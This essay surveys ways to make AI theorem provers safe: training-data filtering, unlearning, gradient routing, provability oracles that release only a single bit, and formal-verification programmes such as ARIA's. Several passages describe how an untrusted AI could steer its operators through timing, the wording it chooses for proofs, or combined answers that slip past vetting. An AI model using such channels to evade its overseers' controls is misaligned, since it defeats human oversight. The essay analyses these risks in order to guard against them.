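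Both sides mostly argued about what the system would know. Training a network on clean data can keep facts about viruses out of it, but doesn't guarantee that it would be slow to learn them later. If Yudkowsky is right that great skill at proof comes with general cognitive abilities, a prover trained on clean data might learn biology quickly once someone gave it a way to read. If he is wrong, it might learn biology no faster than a network that had never been trained on proofs.

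### Skills that depend on other skills

Clean data might also fail to produce a strong prover. Some skills are very hard for a network to learn until it has learned simpler ones, as *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated with an artificial task. The simpler skills may lie outside the chosen subject.

Their networks received a row of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. The positions differed from task to task, and the network had to learn them from examples. A harder task was to do the same for all 16 positions together. A few extra inputs indicated which task to do.

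When training included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within two billion when trained on the hard task alone.

The hard task is difficult to learn by itself because partial progress doesn't improve the network's accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, since the last position changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that can already do the simple tasks has little left to learn, because it only has to combine their answers. For example, if the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones, then three of the groups are odd, so the total is odd.

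Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaGeometry didn't either. A prover that covers all of mathematics could also be trained on mathematics alone if the simpler skills it builds on are mathematical, such as arithmetic and elementary logic, because developers could teach those with easy theorems. But human mathematicians also draw on pictures, physical intuition and ordinary language. If a network needs something similar to reach their level in a reasonable time, developers will have to train it broadly and narrow it afterwards.

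### Leaving one subject out

A less drastic form of data filtering keeps general text and removes a single subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They used all the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

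The filter works in two stages. First, a program passes any document that contains fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". A small language model trained to recognise the unwanted subject then checks the rest and discards those it flags. This second stage required less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed words, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of the training.

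O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions were a poor test of knowledge, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects.

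The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it, a total of about 300 million tokens. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text left the filtered models as ignorant as before but quickly weakened the suppression in the others. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of training in absolute terms.

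The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on biology questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit hints in the questions.

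Another of their experiments separates missing knowledge from missing ability. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the right summary, so this tests reading more than biology. Still, it means that filtering had removed facts but left the models able to use those facts when given them.

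O'Brien and colleagues reduced this ability with a second safeguard, which disrupts the network's internal processing of the chosen subject. The two safeguards together worked better than either alone, but they failed when someone both trained the model further on the subject and gave it the relevant passage.

This kind of filtering looks practical for a prover. The filtered models were more than twice the size of AlphaProof's proof network, and text about viruses has little to do with algebra. Developers would need to measure skill at proof directly, however, because the average score over 53 subjects would not reveal a small loss. The resulting prover would lack some dangerous knowledge but would be far from confined to mathematics. To get closer, developers would have to filter out one subject after another, and some are hard to separate from the rest of the data. Examples of persuasion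 occur in novels, letters and advertisements, and code is hard to filter out because Lean proofs are a kind of code.

### Unlearning multiplication

Developers apply unlearning to a finished model, so they don't need to sort the training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English text together with equations and word problems for all four arithmetic operations. They then tried to make it lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

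Their most successful unlearning method trained the model to treat every possible next token as equally likely when it saw a problem such as 6 × 7, while continuing to train it on addition and subtraction. Afterwards, the model solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. A method that interferes with the network's internal activity did worse on both counts, with 62% and 6.8%.

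A model that scored only 1.3% could multiply again with a little more training. Lee and colleagues tested whether better unlearning of the same kind would fix this. They trained a model, which they called the oracle, on data without multiplication or division. They then trained the original model, which could multiply, and a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle's outputs.

Both networks ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. But when all three practised multiplication and division, the original model learned much faster than the oracle and the network that had started from random weights, which learned at about the same rate. The original model must have kept something useful for multiplication that an ordinary test would have missed, because all three gave nearly the same answers before they practised.

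As a remedy, Lee and colleagues used distillation, which trains a new network to imitate another's outputs and is often used to make smaller, cheaper models. They distilled the unlearned model into a network with random weights. The new network learned what the unlearned model still did well, but it relearned multiplication much more slowly than the unlearned model did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

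Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They changed every weight by this formula:

```
new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number
```

With α = 0, the weight stays the same, and with α and β both equal to 1, the random number replaces it. If a weight is 0.80, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the random number is 0.5, the new weight is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A higher α destroys more of what the network had stored, so the removal lasts longer, but the repair takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing and required people to label only 0.01% of the training data.

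These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to narrow a prover, because the method separated multiplication from addition even though the two are closely related. But a model that scores 80% on addition gets one sum in five wrong, which makes it useless for mathematics, and a prover would have to keep skills far more delicate than addition.

A strong reasoner might also rebuild what it had lost. Multiplication can be defined as repeated addition, so a model that could add reliably and apply this definition could work out 4 × 23 as 23 + 23 + 23 + 23 without further training. The small models in the experiment probably could not do much reasoning of this sort, but a superhuman prover could. It could not recover facts about a particular virus this way, because those depend on observations and do not follow from anything the model still knows.

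### Keeping a skill in one place

Removal would be simpler if each skill occupied its own part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to encourage this during training. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which is a list of how much to change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a number chosen in advance, usually 1 or 0. If an example about chemistry would raise one weight by 0.3 and lower another by 0.2, multiplying by 0 and 1 leaves the first weight alone and changes only the second. The network then has to store what it learns from chemistry in weights that the developer set aside and can later delete.

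A developer could build a prover by sending everything the network learns from proofs to one region and everything it learns from general text to another, then deleting the second region. The developer doesn't have to label every example, which is an advantage over strict filtering.

Routing controls where the network learns but not which parts it uses. Signals still pass through both regions during a proof, so the mathematical region may come to rely on results from the general region. If the network learned from ordinary text how to follow a long argument, deleting the general region could also ruin its proofs. Training the mathematical region on some general text would avoid this, but the prover would then keep whatever else it learned from that text.

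Without routing, skills tend to spread through the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of the odd-or-even task, then pruned them by deleting the neurons (the network's basic units) that contributed least to the first family. They pruned as heavily as they could without permanently losing the first skill, but after a little more training the networks could often recover some of the second. The amount recovered varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In some, the two skills happened to be separate enough for pruning to remove one completely.

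The results improved when Michaud and colleagues first trained the network on the skill they wanted to keep, while penalizing each neuron by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This penalty favors shutting down whole neurons that the chosen skill doesn't need. After this training, the unwanted skill didn't come back, no matter how much of the network they pruned.

They also tried to narrow a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, to predicting the text of Python code files. Pruning the model and then training it further on Python took less data than training a new one by distillation or from scratch. But after enough further training, it made no difference whether they had deleted the neurons that mattered least for Python or neurons chosen at random. So the model doesn't seem to have had a set of Python neurons that they could keep.

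They did not check what the pruned language models could still do besides Python, so the experiment shows how to make a model smaller but not whether it became narrower. Their preference for pruning over distillation therefore doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues. Pruning saves compute by reusing what the network has already learned, which may also preserve skills the developer wanted to remove. Distillation into random weights takes more compute but transfers fewer of those skills.

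### Why reasoning is harder to remove than facts

All these methods require someone to specify what to remove. This is manageable for facts. O'Brien and colleagues could start from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subject and a set of questions with definite answers.

Other researchers had less success than O'Brien and colleagues when they filtered out toxic and harmful text. Models trained without such text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge.

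General reasoning, though not a tendency in their sense, also comes from more than a small share of the training documents. Detective stories, court judgments and repair manuals all contain reasoning from evidence. A filter that removed every example of reasoning outside mathematics would remove most of the text worth training on.

Unlearning has a similar problem, because it needs one set of examples to keep and another to remove. A detective who rules out suspects one by one reasons in much the same way as a mathematician who proves a theorem by considering every case. If the proof goes into the set to keep and the detective's reasoning into the set to remove, training works both to preserve and to disrupt any part of the network they share. The model might learn a superficial distinction, such as doing badly whenever a problem mentions people. It would then fail tests of ordinary reasoning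 but could still have the full underlying ability.

Testing for a missing skill is also harder than testing for missing facts. If a model does no better than chance on questions about viruses, and practice on other subjects doesn't help, it probably lacks the facts. But a prover that fails to plan a delivery round may be able to plan and only lack basic facts about deliveries. Testers could measure how quickly it learns to plan one, as in the test proposed earlier for AlphaProof, but it isn't obvious how slow the learning must be for the prover to count as confined.

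Michaud and colleagues end by asking why a general model is good at many things. If it has learned a large number of separate circuits, each suited to its own task, developers should in principle be able to copy the ones for mathematics into a smaller network and leave the others behind. But if the model's intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow system that is as strong as a general one. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated much the same question in 2021, and the experiments so far are too small to settle it.

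## Limiting the questions asked and the answers released

If developers can't confine a prover's skills to mathematics, they can still restrict which statements it receives and how much of its output anyone sees. At the extreme, the prover is a general model with every dangerous skill, but people choose the theorem beforehand and learn only whether the model found a proof.

### From any question to a single bit

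Yudkowsky worked through this idea in a dialogue for a website of explanatory articles, Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a system of axioms strong enough for most of mathematics. One speaker, Alice, thinks an AI that only answers questions must be much safer than one that acts. The other, Bob, keeps finding gaps, and Alice closes them with further restrictions:

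| Alice's restriction | What it removes | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Direct action in the world | It is also less useful, and its aims may still be wrong |
| It runs in isolation, with one link for its answers | Other contact with the world | It can still influence the people who read the answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | Knowledge it could use on its readers | It may infer a lot from its own code |
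| Each answer is only a few bits | Room for a persuasive message | The moment at which it answers also carries information |
| The answer comes out at a fixed time | That extra information | A few bits can't say anything interesting |
| It proves theorems chosen in advance, and a checker outputs only 0 or 1 | Its freedom to choose what to say | The system might work, but it is now useless |

Before the last step, Alice tries to find a use for a few bits by suggesting that the AI be asked which of two policies would better get the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Bob answers that if the AI's aims are wrong, its choice could steer the world towards an outcome that only the AI wants. One bit is enough for this, because nothing outside the AI determines which answer it gives.

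With a theorem, by contrast, the AI has to supply a valid proof to get a 1 out of the checker, so it can't make a false statement look true unless the checker has a bug or the axioms are faulty. The checker then discards the proof, and in Alice's version somebody destroys the checker with thermite. The AI can therefore influence the answer only by proving the theorem or failing to.

### How much an answer can carry

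A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. Ten such answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so they carry at most ten bits. One megabyte of proof text is eight million ones and zeros, so it can carry up to eight million bits. The number of different texts of that length has about 2.4 million digits.

People can vet a short list of possible answers but not a long one. Before asking ten yes-or-no questions, a committee could in principle go through all 1,024 outcomes and decide what it would do after each, but nobody could do this for every possible megabyte of text.

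In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a system that may only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be harmless. They also showed how the vetting can fail when answers are combined. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle can send only one of 32 messages, all harmless alone, but together they can send any of 1,024 combinations, which nobody has vetted. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to judge and reward each answer before they ask for the next. Sarma and Hay list a related precaution, which is to reset the system after every question so that it can't influence its user gradually.

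With a provability oracle, the system has less choice than the number of bits suggests. If it can prove only six of ten statements, the other four outputs have to be 0. It can still withhold any of the six proofs, which leaves 64 possible sequences, or six bits. If it could also choose which minute of an hour to reply in, the timing would add almost six bits per answer, so Alice is right to fix the reply time.

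Answers this small may still be useful in practice. A commenter on *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post about using a powerful AI that nobody trusts, objected that a 1 would show only that a design meeting some specification exists. The reply was that people can recover the design itself by asking more questions, much as seven questions were enough to find a factor of 8051.

Recovering a design releases many more bits, but the system may have little control over them. Suppose a puzzle's only solutions are 011 and 110, and people ask for a proof that some solution begins with 0. If the system withholds the proof and they take this to mean "no", they will find 110, so the system will have steered them away from 011.

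People can prevent this by also asking for a proof of the opposite statement, that no solution begins with 0. That statement is false, so the system can't prove it. If the system proves neither statement, people know the question is unsettled and stop. If they follow this rule and always take 0 where a 0 is possible, the system can't lead them to 110.

A one-megabyte design takes about eight million such steps, which give people eight million bits. The questions and the axioms determine all of these bits, and the system can only affect how far people get before they have to stop. There are about eight million possible stopping points, so its choice among them carries roughly 23 bits.

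The drawback is that proving a negative can be very hard. The system can prove that a solution exists by producing one, but to prove that none exists, it has to rule out every candidate. The forum post suggests interactive proofs, in which a checker asks the prover randomly chosen questions and catches a false claim with very high probability. This method works for some problems whose ordinary proofs would be far too long to read, though the post leaves open how much extra computing the prover would need.

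A design that people extract this way may still be dangerous if their specification left something out, but the system can't have chosen it because it is dangerous.

### Reading the proofs and choosing the theorems

Mathematicians usually want the proof as well as the verdict. The checker would accept any valid proof of the theorem, so if people read the proof, the system can choose which one they see.

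Some of that choice has nothing to do with mathematics. If a proof names 1,000 intermediate results and the system picks each name from 64 possibilities, the names alone carry 6,000 bits. A program can delete the comments, replace the names with numbers and put independent steps in a standard order. But it can't standardise the ideas in the proof without removing what mathematicians wanted to read.

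Sarma and Hay warn that an oracle could use hard-to-verify answers to carry out plans its user doesn't notice. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but not why the system chose that proof over another. The danger is greater with a general model, which has been trained on a lot of writing about persuasion, than with a prover that has had no exposure to people.

Near the end of the dialogue, Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well as prove them. It might, for example, outline a design for an AI and prove something about that design. Bob is alarmed because this would let the system convey much more information to people and give it many ways to influence how they build later AIs.

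The system can convey more information if it writes its own statements than if it picks them from a list that people wrote. Picking one of 1,024 statements conveys ten bits, while a statement of 1,000 characters, using 100 different symbols, can convey more than 6,600. But I think the content matters more than the number of bits. The system could give a valid proof of a theorem about a proposed AI, on a property that people care about, while the design also had a dangerous property that the theorem didn't mention. When people choose the theorem, they can at least ask about the properties that worry them.

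### What the checker's verdict covers

A checker verifies the proof, but not whether the statement expresses what its writer meant. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier was false, so a prover would have failed to prove it, which might have alerted somebody. A faulty statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it.

Suppose a bank wants to prove that a withdrawal can never take an account below zero, and someone writes this in Lean:

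```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    balance - amount ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The last line cites a fact from Lean's library, that no natural number is less than zero. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is useless to the bank because Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers to give 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. With a balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80, Lean calculates 50 − 80 = 0, while the real account would be overdrawn by 30.

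If the bank replaces `Nat` with `Int`, Lean's name for whole numbers including negative ones, the statement becomes false and so has no proof. A balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80 are a counterexample. To get a true and useful theorem, the bank has to add the premise that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance, and then make sure its software enforces this.

An oracle that releases only a 1 would make this mistake harder to notice. Anyone who saw the proof would wonder why a claim about banking software needed only one line. The operator could catch many such errors by releasing just one more bit, showing whether the proof was longer than some limit.

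AI systems also have difficulty writing correct specifications. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, given one attempt per task on the Verina software verification problems, wrote a sound and complete specification 51.0% of the time and a successful proof only 3.6% of the time. Logical Intelligence has since reported a perfect score on Verina. As proofs become easier to obtain, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the specifications.

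### Whether a verdict is worth having

Alice first proposes asking her finished oracle whether ZF can prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Bob asks how this would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. He grants that it might put some fields decades ahead, but he considers this one more contribution among many.

Bob then describes the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky studied the theory of safe AI. By the time researchers there knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they almost always knew whether it was true. In the rare exceptions, the uncertainty lasted a week at most. Most of their effort went into thinking up the theorems, so he estimates that an oracle available from the start would have put them only a week or a month ahead.

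This is a good argument about a young field in which researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Older fields have many precise conjectures that remain unresolved. For example, mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and a single reliable 1 would have removed the assumption from all of them. They would not have needed to see the proof, although they would have missed any new ideas in it.

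*Relevant limited AI* makes the objection more general. It argues that nobody has stated a plan that would save the world if people could tell which theorems ZF can prove. Agreeing to build only provability oracles would not work either, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stop everyone from building other kinds of AI. The objection is sound but limited, since saving the world is a very high standard that a cure for malaria would also fail to meet.

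### Plans that rely on verified proofs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a much larger role for proofs. They divide programming into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and AI would do most of the rest, but it would never write the proof checker. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines long, so a person can read all of it.

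Under this plan, special hardware would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want such hardware in drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI. The plan releases far more than one bit, because people run a program that an AI wrote. The program must satisfy the specification, but the AI can still choose anything the specification doesn't mention, such as what else the program does with its data.

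They argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a capable enough AI may find it. The logic is right, but a proof can exist without anyone having found it, and even the shortest proof that a system is safe could be too long to write down.

The programming part of the plan has advanced quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested how often ordinary language models could write a program and prove that it met a formal specification. Their success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in a version of Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools automate part of the proof. On the easier task of verifying programs in Dafny, the best rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said that his team was applying the approach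 to the messaging app Signal.

Skill at mathematical proof may not be enough to verify software. Announcing a talk on the subject in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, Lummis (2026) warned that the techniques behind the most impressive mathematical proofs can't be directly applied to this task.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme with similar aims and a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued that testing can't certify very capable systems, because they may reach situations that no tester thought of. He pointed to Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player who beat programs considered stronger than AlphaGo by surrounding their stones in a pattern they failed to recognise. Dalrymple thought that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, but that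 people could use one to develop solutions that they could then certify.

ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that enforce those guarantees. It later stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

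In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for writing and checking formal models, dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and put cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system. ARIA invited proposals for security work until 1 July 2026, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

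The programme now relies on general models to do the proving, so it restricts what people accept from an AI without limiting the AI's skills. It may even add to those skills. ARIA plans to publish its tools, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on them, partly because a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than software tests.

### Proofs about the physical world

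The main criticism of these plans is that a proof about symbols doesn't establish safety in the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so perfect software verification would leave the other 80%.

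Biology is much further from proof. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a proof that a new virus was harmless would have to cover years of their behaviour.

One reader called this criticism uncharitable, because advocates of formal verification also propose narrower guarantees. For example, a DNA synthesis machine might come with a proof that it can't make certain listed pathogens. The proof would cover how the machine checks each order against the list, so it wouldn't need a model of the human body. I think the reader is right about the narrow proposal, but Tegmark and Omohundro also say that AI should release only biological designs that are provably safe for humans, and the criticism still applies to that idea.

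Even the narrow guarantee helps only if the machine in the laboratory matches the proof's description. The critic expects that confirming this would take continuous physical inspection. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the programme's open problems.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, argues that advocates of formal methods claim too much. The speaker likes formal methods, but says that proving an AI safe according to a model of the world only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model is accurate. The speaker also doubts that an AI built as a tool can stay one, since anyone can ask it what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat. This is a weakness in a system that gives advice, but less of one in a provability oracle, because something else would have to turn every new situation into a theorem.

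These criticisms are weakest in computer security, where the thing to protect is itself a program. Ammann cites seL4, a small verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is moving towards cybersecurity, where proofs are most likely to hold up in practice.

### Correct answers that are dangerous to know

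All these restrictions are meant to stop an untrustworthy system from misleading people. They don't help if a true answer is dangerous to know. In a 2022 forum thread about the dangers of an AI that only proves theorems, one commenter imagined people asking it mathematical questions about the great unsolved problems of physics and getting correct answers that made it easy to build weapons far worse than any that exist.

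The need for premises offers some protection in physics, because people would still have to find out by experiment which theory describes our universe. It offers none in cryptography. If the AI proved that a widely used code can be broken quickly, criminals would benefit from learning that result even without seeing the proof, because they would know that a method was worth searching for.

Limiting the number of bits does little about this, since about a thousand true yes-or-no answers are enough to break an RSA key. Before submitting a statement, an operator who wants to avoid dangerous answers has to consider what would happen if it had a proof and if it didn't. If the question is about the security of a code, the operator could arrange to tell the code's maintainers first, so that they could replace it before anyone else learned of a weakness.

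An operator can limit questions and answers only for its own prover. By late 2026 several companies had systems that could settle open problems in mathematics, so someone refused by one company could ask another.
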